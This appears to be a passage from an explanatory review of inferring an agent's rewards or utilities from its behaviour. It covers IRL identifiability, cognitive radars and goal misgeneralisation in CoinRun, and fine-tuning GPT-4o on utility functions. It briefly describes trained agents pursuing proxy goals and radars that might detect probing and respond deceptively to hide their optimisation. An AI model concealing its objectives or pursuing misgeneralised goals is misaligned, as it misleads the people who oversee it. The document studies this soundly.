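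To apply this to the stockroom, suppose for now that orders are free, a stocked day has reward x, an empty day has reward y, and the agent orders every morning. The room will be stocked from tomorrow on, whatever its state today, so starting with a stocked room is worth x − y more than starting with an empty one. Ordering is optimal whenever x is at least y, such as when x is 3 and y is 0, or when both are 0. If both are 0, every policy is optimal, including one that never orders anything.

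Economists can exclude a constant utility from budget tests by assuming that more of a good is better. States such as "stocked" and "empty" don't come in quantities, so inverse reinforcement learning needs some other way to exclude the zero reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) recount in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the early algorithms looked for the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this gives x = 1 and y = −1. But the orders fit x = 0.1 and y = 0 equally well, so the choice between these pairs comes from the algorithm, not the agent's behaviour.

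### Probabilities for a sequence of actions

An optimal agent never takes an inferior action, so a single morning of waiting would refute the model. Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy inference in 2008, and it has since largely replaced the margin method. It gives each course of action a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, which makes such a morning less likely but still possible. At each step, the resulting policy is a logit in Q, where Q also accounts for the agent's later randomness. The choice precision β is the inverse of the weight on the bonus for randomness.

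With a lead of 0.5 for ordering and a precision of 1, the agent orders with probability 0.62. Conversely, an observer who sees the agent order on 62 mornings out of 100 can estimate the lead multiplied by the precision as ln(62/38), or 0.49. This rules out the zero reward, under which the agent would order on about half of all mornings. To work out the worth of a stocked day from this estimate, the observer also has to know the price of an order, the discount rate and the precision.

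An observer who knows the discount rate γ and the precision, and has unlimited data, still cannot determine the reward uniquely. If Φ is any function that gives each state a number, called its potential, then adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′ does not change which policies are best. The agent gains the potential of a state on entering it and loses the same amount, after discounting, on leaving it. Over the long run, every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ of the starting state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour in one environment identifies the reward only up to such a potential, and traces the result to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002.

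If we give the stocked state a potential of 3 and the empty state a potential of 0, the agent's reward changes as follows.

| Stockroom and action | Original reward | Reward after adding the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Stocked, order | 2 | 0.5 |
| Stocked, wait | 3 | 0 |
| Empty, order | −1 | 0.5 |
| Empty, wait | 0 | 0 |

The original reward describes an agent that wants the factory supplied and dislikes paying for it. The new one describes an agent that likes placing orders and doesn't care about steel. Both agents order with probability 0.62 every morning.

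A reward function can even merely restate the behaviour. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that the logarithm of the policy is a reward that reproduces the policy exactly. For the purchasing agent, this gives −0.47 for ordering and −0.97 for waiting. Every state then has a value of zero, so future states don't affect the modelled agent's choices, and the two rewards only record how often it orders and how often it waits.

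### When the ambiguity spoils a forecast

None of this affects held-out prediction, because an observer who has fitted the first hundred mornings will forecast the next hundred equally well with either reward in the table.

If the supplier goes bankrupt and the agent knows that orders will no longer arrive, the agent that wants steel orders with probability 0.27, because an order now costs it 1 and brings nothing in return. The agent that likes ordering still orders with probability 0.62. A trained agent may have come to value ordering itself even though its designers rewarded it for keeping the factory supplied, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. Skalse and Abate show more generally that, for all three standard behavioural models, a reward inferred in one environment may have the wrong optimal policies once the transition function or the discount rate changes, though a change in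 the starting state does not cause this problem.

The most direct remedy is to watch the agent in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that this can reduce the ambiguity. After the bankruptcy, each morning of waiting nearly doubles the odds that the agent wants steel. If no second environment is available, the analyst can make an assumption about the reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a formula for all the rewards that fit a given policy and narrows them down by assuming, for example, that the reward is sparse, meaning zero in most places. Such an assumption can pick the wrong agent. In the table, the original reward has three nonzero entries and the new one has two, so assuming sparsity favours the agent that likes ordering.

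Another response is to accept the ambiguity and limit the loss it can cause. According to Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the set that fits and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the option whose largest loss, across all the rewards in the set, is smallest. Suppose someone must program a replacement for the purchasing agent after the bankruptcy, and the two rewards in the table are the only candidates. Always ordering loses 1 a day if the original agent wanted steel, while always waiting loses 0.5 a day if it liked ordering. Ordering on a random third of the days limits the expected loss to a third of a unit a day in both cases. The larger this worst-case loss, the less the observed behaviour helps with the task. But the method is for acting on an agent's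 preferences, and it gives no probability for what the agent itself will do.

### Separating what an agent wants from how it plans

All these results take the behavioural model as given. Armstrong and Mindermann examine what an observer can infer without one. They describe an agent as a reward function and a planner. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if the planner produces that policy from that reward function. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function there is a compatible planner. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the given policy for every reward function.

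The sign-reversed logit mentioned earlier is a less contrived case. Rewards of 2 and 1 at a precision of 1 give the first action a probability of 0.73, and so do rewards of −2 and −1 at a precision of −1. The forecasts are identical, but the first agent usually chooses the action it prefers, while the second usually chooses the one it likes less.

Watching the agent in more environments would distinguish a lover of steel from a lover of orders, but it cannot reveal whether the agent's reward and planner have both been reversed. The reversed agent behaves like the original in every environment, so the reversal matters only to someone who wants to satisfy the agent's preferences or judge its mistakes, not to someone predicting its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how much it can matter. If any reward function might be the true one, then for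 every policy an assistant could follow, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

The natural reply is that an agent which reliably acts against its own wishes is a far-fetched explanation, and that we should prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann test this reply by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Running any compatible planner on its reward produces the policy, so the policy takes hardly any more code than the simplest compatible pair. But a few more lines turn the policy into any of three degenerate pairs:

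- a planner that always produces this policy, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that looks only at the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else;
- the same planner and reward with both signs reversed.

All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing the signs of a sensible explanation adds almost nothing to its length, so we cannot use simplicity to tell the sensible explanation from its opposite either.

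The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones. One argument is that a full account of human bias has to contain many particular facts. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another is that people in different cultures disagree about which behaviour is rational, and even one person's judgement can change between occasions, so a sensible explanation contains information that isn't in the behaviour.

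Unlike a reversed sign, the degenerate pairs can make a forecast wrong. Each describes an agent that does the same thing in the same state whatever the consequences, so it would keep ordering steel from a bankrupt supplier. If the real agent plans ahead, a forecaster who chose a degenerate pair as the simplest explanation would wrongly expect it to keep ordering.

### Adding assumptions about the agent

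Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that no amount of behaviour could establish. People evidently make such assumptions all the time when they judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgements often agree. If a man goes red in the face, shouts and starts hitting people, onlookers will say he is angry, and afterwards he will probably say so too. A program could use this agreement by treating one person's opinion about another's preferences as evidence of those preferences.

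This is plausible for people because they are built alike, and the machinery they use to understand themselves also works on other people. It is much less plausible for a purchasing program, but an engineer who can read the program's planner in its code can rule out the reversed agent without an assumption.

Another way to add assumptions is to specify the mistakes the agent might make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1 / (1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1, an agent prefers 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow, because it values them at 100 and 55. It also prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30 days, because it values them at 3.44 and 3.23. On day 30, it changes its mind and takes the 100.

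A naive agent does not foresee such changes of mind, while a sophisticated agent does. In one of their examples, Alice is naive and sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which leads past a doughnut shop. Once close to the shop, she gives in and eats there. An optimal agent that preferred the café would not have stopped, and one that preferred doughnuts would have gone to another branch of the same chain, which was nearer to where she started. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop.

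Their program considers many possible agents with different utilities, beliefs, discounting and noise, and uses Bayes' rule to work out which are likely given the observed walks. In one test, an agent ate doughnuts on two outings and went to the café on one. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. When time inconsistency was left out, the same method inferred a preference for doughnuts and attributed the café visit to noise, which made its forecasts of later choices very uncertain. The more realistic account of the agent's mistakes therefore changed both the inferred preference and the forecast. Still, 0.59 is not far above one half, and the figure depends on the prior probability of high noise. The observed walks can also fit more than one explanation. Beth's detour would make equal sense if she wanted to eat at a noodle shop on that route and didn't know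 it was closed.

To check the program, Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to rate explanations of such walks. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that the walker had succumbed to temptation or avoided it. This shows that the program interprets behaviour roughly as people do, but not that either interpretation is right, because the walkers were invented. Evans and colleagues also give the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit. A model could predict every cigarette this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

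Researchers have also tried to learn an agent's mistakes from data instead of specifying them. In 2019, Shah and colleagues learned the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps, but ran into considerable practical difficulties.

### What a wrong model of the agent costs

No behavioural model of a person will be exactly right, and the same goes for many trained agents. Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors in such a model an observer can tolerate. Assuming Boltzmann rationality is fairly safe if the observer only needs to know which policies are best for the agent, because the agent then only has to take its best actions most often and every other action occasionally. If the observer wants the agent's whole ranking of policies, the agent has to be Boltzmann-rational. The observer can be wrong about the precision, but only if the true precision is positive, so the guarantee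 excludes Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed agent. Assuming that the agent is optimal is not safe if the model contains any error.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or transition function. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies alike, to 1. It shows that however small the error in the discount rate or transition function, the distance cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate call very large. In 2022, they had thought that a small error in either would presumably lead to a small error in the reward.

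Potentials explain how a tiny error in the discount rate can reverse which action the agent prefers. If the purchasing agent's reward includes a potential of 300 for the stocked state, the added terms cancel at a discount rate of 0.5, and ordering still leads waiting by 0.5. At a discount rate of 0.51, the added terms fail to cancel by 3, and waiting leads by 2.47. An observer who sees only the agent's behaviour at 0.5 can't tell whether its reward contains such a potential.

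This statement concerns the worst case, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that it may not apply to an observer who can exclude strange rewards. But less extreme errors can also make a forecast wrong. Suppose the analyst knows that an order costs 1 and that the precision is 1, and has to infer only the worth of a stocked day. The analyst assumes a discount rate of 0.9 when it is really 0.5. To explain the lead of 0.5, the analyst will put the worth of a stocked day at 1.67 instead of 3. The two errors cancel as long as deliveries take one night. If deliveries start to take two nights, the analyst expects the agent to order with probability 0.59, while the true probability is 0.44.

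Small errors in the observed policy can distort the inferred reward just as badly. For a broad class of behavioural models, including Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, Skalse and Abate prove that no limit on such errors guarantees a distance below 1. For example, an agent that orders on 50.1% of mornings leans very slightly towards ordering, and one that orders on 49.9% leans as slightly towards waiting. Their measure ignores the strength of a preference, so it treats these two agents as opposites, even though a forecaster would hardly notice the difference between them.

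Experiments support part of the theory. According to Skalse and Abate's summary, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model becomes more accurate.

### Language models as interpreters of people

Language models learn from text in which people often explain what others do, so they may have picked up the assumptions people make about one another. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o. They ran the inference experiments in April and May 2024.

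The models first predicted which of two gambles a person would choose, for example a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10. The predictions covered 9,831 problems, and an earlier study had recorded at least 15 people's choices on each one. The table gives the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering. In this comparison, a rational chooser always takes the gamble with the higher expected value.

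| Source of the forecasts or choices | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with rational choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People themselves | | 0.48 |

GPT-4o thus predicted that people would make nearly rational choices. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

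Reasoning made some forecasts worse by one measure. GPT-4-Turbo's mean squared error against people's choices was 0.137 without reasoning and 0.160 with it, even though its forecasts without reasoning had a correlation of only 0.41 with rational choices. Once the models reasoned, they gave the same answer every time, so Liu and colleagues asked only once per problem. Each forecast was therefore all or nothing, which probably explains the higher error. If 60% of people choose a gamble, a forecast of 100% has a squared error of 0.16, while a forecast of 50% has one of 0.01.

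The models did much better at the inverse task. Liu and colleagues took it from a 2017 experiment by Jern and colleagues, in which people saw 47 choices between groups of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For instance, choosing that sweet over two others combined is stronger evidence of liking it than taking it when nothing else was offered. Liu and colleagues had the language models compare the choices in pairs, then ranked the choices by how many comparisons each won.

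With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. Jern and colleagues derived another ranking by assuming that the chooser follows a logit model and applying Bayes' rule. This ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with GPT-4o's and 0.98 with people's. When the items were electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlation between GPT-4o's ranking and people's fell to 0.87.

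Nobody checked the rankings against what a real chooser liked, so this agreement does not measure accuracy. The people in Jern's experiment interpreted others as nearly rational, but the gambling data show that real choices can depart far from that. A program that adopted people's shared assumptions about one another could therefore reach conclusions that people accept and still predict their choices badly. It is not certain that people would have made the same errors as the language models about these gambles, because Liu and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict the choices. They cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich that suggests people would err in the same direction, because its participants expected others to be closer to neutral about risk than those others were.

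## Tests on machines built or trained for a known objective

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer cannot separate what an agent wants from how it plans using its behaviour alone. But the designers of a machine often know which objective they gave it, so an analyst can check an inferred utility function against that objective, or predict the machine's behaviour directly from the objective.

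Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that artificial agents may fit economists' assumptions of rationality better than people do. AI researchers try to build agents that perceive the world and act to advance specified goals. Such agents would resemble *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of neoclassical economics, and the paper calls the machine version *machina economicus*. If the researchers succeed, or come close, economic theories that describe people badly could be accurate for these machines.

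The argument depends on the agent competently pursuing the goal its designers specified and keeping that goal in new situations. It also depends on the forecaster knowing which options the agent has and what the agent knows about them. These conditions are most likely to hold for a program that computes the utility of each option and picks the option with the highest. They are less certain for a trained agent, because training rewards behaviour and the designers cannot simply look up the resulting goal.

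### Prices and budgets for a radar

A cognitive radar adapts its signal to what it has learned about a target, for example by reshaping its pulses or moving its beam. Engineers design it as an optimiser with limited resources. In *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2020) take the position of an opponent who flies drones near the radar and records its emissions to find out whether the radar is maximising a utility function and, if so, which functions fit.

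They answer this with Afriat's theorem. The drones' manoeuvres play the part of prices, and the radar's response plays the part of the bundle. In one version, the radar divides its time among several drones. It tracks each with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines noisy measurements with a model of the target's motion and also computes how uncertain its estimate is. The price of a drone is the precision, or inverse uncertainty, with which the filter predicts that drone's state at the start of a period. The quantity is the share of the period that the radar spends on the drone. The budget constraint is

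price₁ × time₁ + price₂ × time₂ + … ≤ p*

where p* is the average precision the radar can achieve with its resources. A drone that flies erratically is harder to predict, so its price is low and the radar has a reason to spend more time on it. The opponent can therefore set the prices by choosing how the drones fly.

Another version of the test uses a single drone and the radar's pulses. The prices are the strengths of the drone's random accelerations in different directions of its motion, and the quantities are the accuracies of the radar's measurements in each direction. The price-weighted sum of the accuracies is a signal-to-noise ratio, which the radar's resources limit. Extra accuracy makes the radar easier to detect or less able to track other targets.

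Afriat's theorem also requires the agent to use its whole budget. The radar does this if its utility always rises with accuracy, since it could turn any unused resources into more accuracy. The opponent doesn't need to know the size of the budget, because the Afriat inequalities contain only differences in resource use, but it must know the rate at which the radar can trade one kind of accuracy for another. If the real limit is something other than the assumed budget, such as heat in the transmitter, the test compares the radar's response with alternatives that weren't available to it.

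Krishnamurthy and colleagues also consider a radar that saves effort while keeping its tracking error below a limit. The Kalman filter's equations then make the budget line curved. An extension of Afriat's theorem covers this case, although the utility function it constructs need not be concave.

### Telling noise from inconsistency

An opponent who measures the radar's response imperfectly may see contradictions that aren't there. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore look for the smallest allowance Φ that makes the Afriat inequalities solvable:

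U_i ≤ U_j + λ_j × (p_j·(x_i − x_j) + Φ)

The purchasing agent's contradictory purchases of steel and aluminium, (2, 4) and (4, 2), need an allowance of 2, because each bundle would have cost 2 less than the budget on the day the agent bought the other. The observer then simulates the measurement errors many times, each time recording the largest difference in cost that the errors alone create between any two periods. If this difference exceeds Φ in more than, say, 5% of the simulations, the observer accepts that the agent is a maximiser.

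Suppose the errors in the four recorded quantities are independent and normally distributed. With a standard deviation of 0.3, they create a difference of more than 2 about 3.5% of the time, so the test rejects the hypothesis that the agent is a maximiser. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the figure is about 21%, and the same record passes. The test wrongly rejects a true maximiser at most 5% of the time, but it doesn't limit how often an agent that maximises nothing passes, so poor instruments make an agent look more rational.

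All the radars in the paper are simulated. In one experiment without noise, the radar responded to 50 random probes by maximising the product of two accuracies, their sum, or a weighted product. The responses satisfied the Afriat inequalities in all three cases, while random responses failed with high probability. Afriat's theorem guarantees a pass for any radar that maximises such a utility within the assumed budget, so the passes test the method's implementation but not whether real radars meet its assumptions.

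The noisy experiments are more informative. With three targets and 20 periods, when noise was low, the test easily separated a maximising radar from one that responded at random. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the two looked almost identical. Krishnamurthy and colleagues then ran an algorithm that repeatedly adjusted the drones' manoeuvres to reduce wrong acceptances. The estimated rate fell from 1 to about 0.2 over 200 rounds, so the test's error rate depended heavily on the choice of probes.

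In this last simulation, the radar that was supposed to fail maximised a weighted product in every period but drew new weights each time. The test therefore detected changing preferences, not a failure to optimise. A radar that spent fixed shares of its budget without optimising anything would pass, like the program that always spent 40% of its budget on steel.

### From a recovered utility to the radar's next response

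Krishnamurthy and colleagues give prediction as a reason for recovering the utility function, and mention that it might help someone spoof or jam the radar. But they use the recovered functions only to classify and describe the simulated radars. In a later monograph, Krishnamurthy proposes forecasting from the whole set of utility functions that fit, which would also give a range around each forecast.

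The width of this range depends on what the forecaster knows about the design. Suppose a radar with a budget of 1 faces prices of 0.5 and 0.25 and responds with accuracies of 1 and 2, spending half its budget on each. If the forecaster knows that the radar's objective is to maximise a weighted product, the form of the utility function is fixed, and the radar always spends the same shares of its budget. The forecaster can infer those shares from this one response and predict that at new prices of 0.2 and 1 the radar will choose 2.5 and 0.5. A forecaster who relies only on GARP can't exclude any way of spending the new budget, because the earlier response would now cost 2.2, which is more than the budget.

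The forecaster also needs to know the radar's estimate of a drone's position, because the radar responds to that estimate even when it is wrong. *Adversarial Radar Inference* (Krishnamurthy, 2020) shows how the drone's operators can infer it. They know the drone's true position and observe the radar's actions, so they can use a second Kalman filter to estimate the output of the radar's own filter. This takes no more computation than the original tracking, but it assumes that they know the equations and settings of the radar's filter.

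Learning can also be slow. In one arrangement, two filters estimate a fixed quantity and each uses the other's results. The variance of the estimate then falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of observations, so halving it takes eight times as many observations instead of twice as many.

A radar might also detect the probing and deliberately respond badly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues exclude this possibility, and suggest future work on designing radars that conceal their optimisation. Such a radar could still optimise an explicit objective well, but an opponent who assumed it always chose its best available response would make poor predictions.

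### The coin and the end of the level

Reinforcement learning adjusts a neural network until its actions earn a lot of reward, but nobody writes a goal into the network. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, using agents that remained competent in new environments.

Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. "Reach the coin" and "go to the end of the level" therefore rationalised the same behaviour, and both would have predicted success on new levels of the same kind.

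When Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end. A forecast based on the designers' reward function would have been wrong, even though the function correctly specified what they wanted. As with the purchasing agent's repeated orders from supplier A, more observations with the coin in its usual place would not have revealed the error.

To test whether the agent was heading right or heading for the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent passed through it all 114 times it got there. They also examined the agent's critic, a part of the trained system that estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that acts. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. A forecaster relying on them would therefore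 have expected the agent to stop at the wall. A trained system can thus contain numbers that look like utilities without choosing the actions they favour.

Other experiments in the paper show how hard it can be to guess the learned goal from the reward. In a maze, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. Langosco and colleagues then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of the cases where the red line didn't block the way. Following either the colour or the shape would have earned the original reward, so a forecaster would have needed to know which feature this kind of network tends to learn.

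Another maze rewarded the agent for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

### When a preference model still fits

An agent that misses the coin might have a different goal or just be failing. Langosco and colleagues distinguish these cases with a method that compares two explanations of the agent's path. The first is that the agent is pursuing some reward, and the second is that it is a device following a fixed rule. The method averages over many possible rewards for the first explanation and many possible rules for the second. The agent counts as goal-directed if its path is more probable under the first explanation.

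Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that an agent was goal-directed in a small grid where the goal could be any accessible square. After the goal had moved, the probability was 0.9999 both for an agent that found the new location and for one that reliably went to the old one. It was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. A preference model can therefore describe a misgeneralising agent well, provided the analyst looks for the agent's actual goal instead of assuming the designers' goal. But the analyst needs to see behaviour in the new environment first, and Langosco and colleagues note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

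More varied training makes the designers' objective a better guide to the agent's behaviour. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it, and more variation helped further. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The amount of variation needed depends on the task. In a maze where the agent looked for cheese, it kept relying on location unless the cheese had been spread over quite a large region in training.

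Follow-up work also shows why the success rate alone can mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent's success rate is little evidence that it even partly cared about the coin. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, and observes that it continued to the right past the coin. The paper also reports that a different kind of agent generalised correctly, but that agent kept learning in the test levels, without any information about reward there, so the test conditions were no longer entirely new to it.

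### Training a language model on a utility function

Designers can train a language model on worked examples of decisions that maximise a specified utility function. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o into two models, one self-interested and one "Kantian", using 400 examples for each. Describing the preferences in a prompt had not made the original model respond properly to changes in payoffs.

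The examples came from a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player cooperates or defects and the other sees this before choosing. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S, with T > R > P > S. The self-interested utility is the player's own expected payoff. The Kantian utility is

0.5 × (expected payoff against the other player) + 0.5 × (payoff if the other player used the same strategy)

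To calculate expected payoffs, Lu and colleagues assumed that the other player cooperates as often as people did in an earlier experiment. Those people cooperated 33% of the time when moving first, 28% after cooperation and 11% after defection.

One self-interested example has T = 90, R = 81, P = 38 and S = 34. The second mover should always defect, because 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. For the first mover, cooperating is worth 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 and defecting is worth 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72, so the player should cooperate. The training text set out these steps and then gave the answer. In about 80% of the examples, the payoffs made the best strategy under the intended utility different from the best strategy under alternatives such as altruism or dislike of inequality.

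Lu and colleagues then tested the models on six versions each of this game and two games that were not in the training data. In the trust game, one player can invest money, which then grows, and the other player returns part of the larger sum or keeps all of it. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes an equal or unequal split, and if the split is unequal, the other accepts or rejects it. Each model played every version 50 times.

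The second mover only has to compare two known payoffs, so its decisions cleanly test the self-interested utility. The table shows which choices maximise this utility and how often the models made them.

| Second mover's decision | Self-interested utility | Original GPT-4o | Self-interested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate after cooperation | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| Cooperate after defection | 0% | 2% | 0% |
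| Return money in the trust game | 0% | 95% | 55% |
| Accept an unequal split | 100% | 92% | 56% |

The utility function predicted the model's choices perfectly in the game used for training, even with new payoffs. In the other two, its accuracy was close to chance. The model also returned money in 77% of trust games where keeping it paid 90, but only 33% of those where keeping it paid 80, the reverse of what self-interest would suggest. In the ultimatum game, fine-tuning moved the model away from the intended utility. The model never accepted an offer of 15, although rejecting one left both players with 10.

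Lu and colleagues describe the model as maximising its payoff in most scenarios, but report that it always cooperated when moving first in the prisoner's dilemma. Based on the model's stated predictions of the other player's behaviour, defecting would have maximised its payoff in all six versions. Based on the expectations in its training examples, cooperating would have done so in only one. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to cooperate from its training data, which included many cases where cooperating first was best.

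This resembles the CoinRun problem. Since T is always greater than R and P greater than S, the second mover's correct answer was "defect" in all 400 examples. The final answers alone could not distinguish a model that compares payoffs from one that always defects as second mover. The written reasoning could have helped, but the tests limited the model to 20 characters, too few to write it out before answering.

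The Kantian model followed its utility more closely in some respects. It cooperated after cooperation in all sessions of five versions of the prisoner's dilemma, but in only 32% of sessions of the version where T was 90, R was 45 and S was 10. In that version, two players using the same strategy would average 50 each if one exploited the other and 45 each if both cooperated, so the Kantian utility favours defecting against a cooperator. But the utility also favours accepting every unequal split in the ultimatum game, since accepting always pays more than rejecting, and the model accepted only 49% of them.

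For comparison, Lu and colleagues also tested o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models trained to reason before answering. Neither had received the fine-tuning, yet both almost never cooperated, except by accepting offers in the ultimatum game. The self-interested utility therefore predicted their second-mover choices in the new games better than it predicted those of the model fine-tuned on it. This supports Parkes and Wellman's expectation that capable artificial agents may resemble *homo economicus*, although these models' behaviour seems to come from general training in reasoning rather than from an explicit objective.

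### Recovering the utility from the model's choices

Because the training utility is known, Lu and colleagues' experiment also shows how well an analyst could recover it from behaviour. They fitted a logit model to each model's choices in all three games, with three preference parameters: envy, the weight on receiving less than the other player; guilt, the weight on receiving more; and the Kantian weight, which is the 0.5 in the formula above.

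| Parameter | Self-interested: training value | Self-interested: fitted | Kantian: training value | Kantian: fitted | Original GPT-4o: fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Guilt | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Kantian weight | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

The fit recovers the Kantian weight fairly well for the Kantian model, but it assigns substantial guilt to a model whose training utility had none. For the self-interested model, the Kantian weight rose from 0.05 before fine-tuning to 0.17 after, moving away from its training value. The standard errors for this model are about 0.01, so sampling error does not explain the gap. Lu and colleagues suggest that the Kantian weight may be hard to identify when a model expects others to behave as it does. The two terms that the weight balances are then almost the same.

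The self-interested model's guilt parameter seems to be a compromise between games. A trustee who has received an investment in the trust game has the same kind of choice as a second mover who faces a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma. Each can take R and leave the other player with R, or take T and leave the other player with S. The model always took T in the prisoner's dilemma but only 45% of the time in the trust game. A guilt parameter of 0 fits its choices in the prisoner's dilemma, but fitting those in the trust game requires a much larger value, so a single value in between doesn't describe its behaviour in either game.

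The fitted choice precision supports the same conclusion. It is 0.57 for the original GPT-4o and only 0.22 for the self-interested model, even though the self-interested model gave the same answer to the prisoner's dilemma in every session. The random term is probably absorbing choices that the three parameters cannot explain. An analyst who treated that term as real randomness would forecast the prisoner's dilemma worse than someone who had noticed the fixed answers. Lu and colleagues treat such parameters as a summary of behaviour and do not claim to have recovered the original model's internal preferences.

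### From games to cars and prices

Lu and colleagues also asked the models about self-driving cars that must either sacrifice their passengers or kill 20 pedestrians. Answering as a passenger, each model rated from 0 to 100 how likely it would be to buy a car that makes each choice. The self-interested model rated the car that sacrifices its passengers at 87.5 when the other passenger was a co-worker and 20 when it was a family member. The Kantian model rated it at about 66 in both cases.

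Lu and colleagues interpret the self-interested model's ratings as self-interest that responds to the stakes. But a self-interested passenger should want the car that protects passengers, and the model rated that car at about 0 in both cases. The training utility assigns value to points in a game, not to the model's life or a relative's, so any forecast about cars depends on values that someone has to add. Lu and colleagues also warn that GPT-4o's earlier safety training may have influenced its answers to moral dilemmas.

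Pricing is a fairer test because profit is a payoff like those in the training games. In each of 300 rounds, two copies of a model set prices for competing products that cost 1 to make. If each firm maximised its own profit in a single round, both would charge 1.473, while a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.925. One prompt emphasised long-run profit, and the other pointed out that undercutting a rival increases sales. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds of three runs.

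| Models setting prices | Long-run profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 1.838 | 1.528 |
| Self-interested | 1.726 | 1.475 |
| Kantian | 1.639 | 1.436 |

With the undercutting prompt, the self-interested models charged almost exactly the competitive price on average, although individual prices varied widely. With the other prompt, they charged 0.25 more. Self-interest can rationalise both results, because a selfish firm can profit from keeping prices high when the game repeats. But the utility function was the same in both cases, so a forecaster would have needed to know how the prompt would affect the model's strategy.

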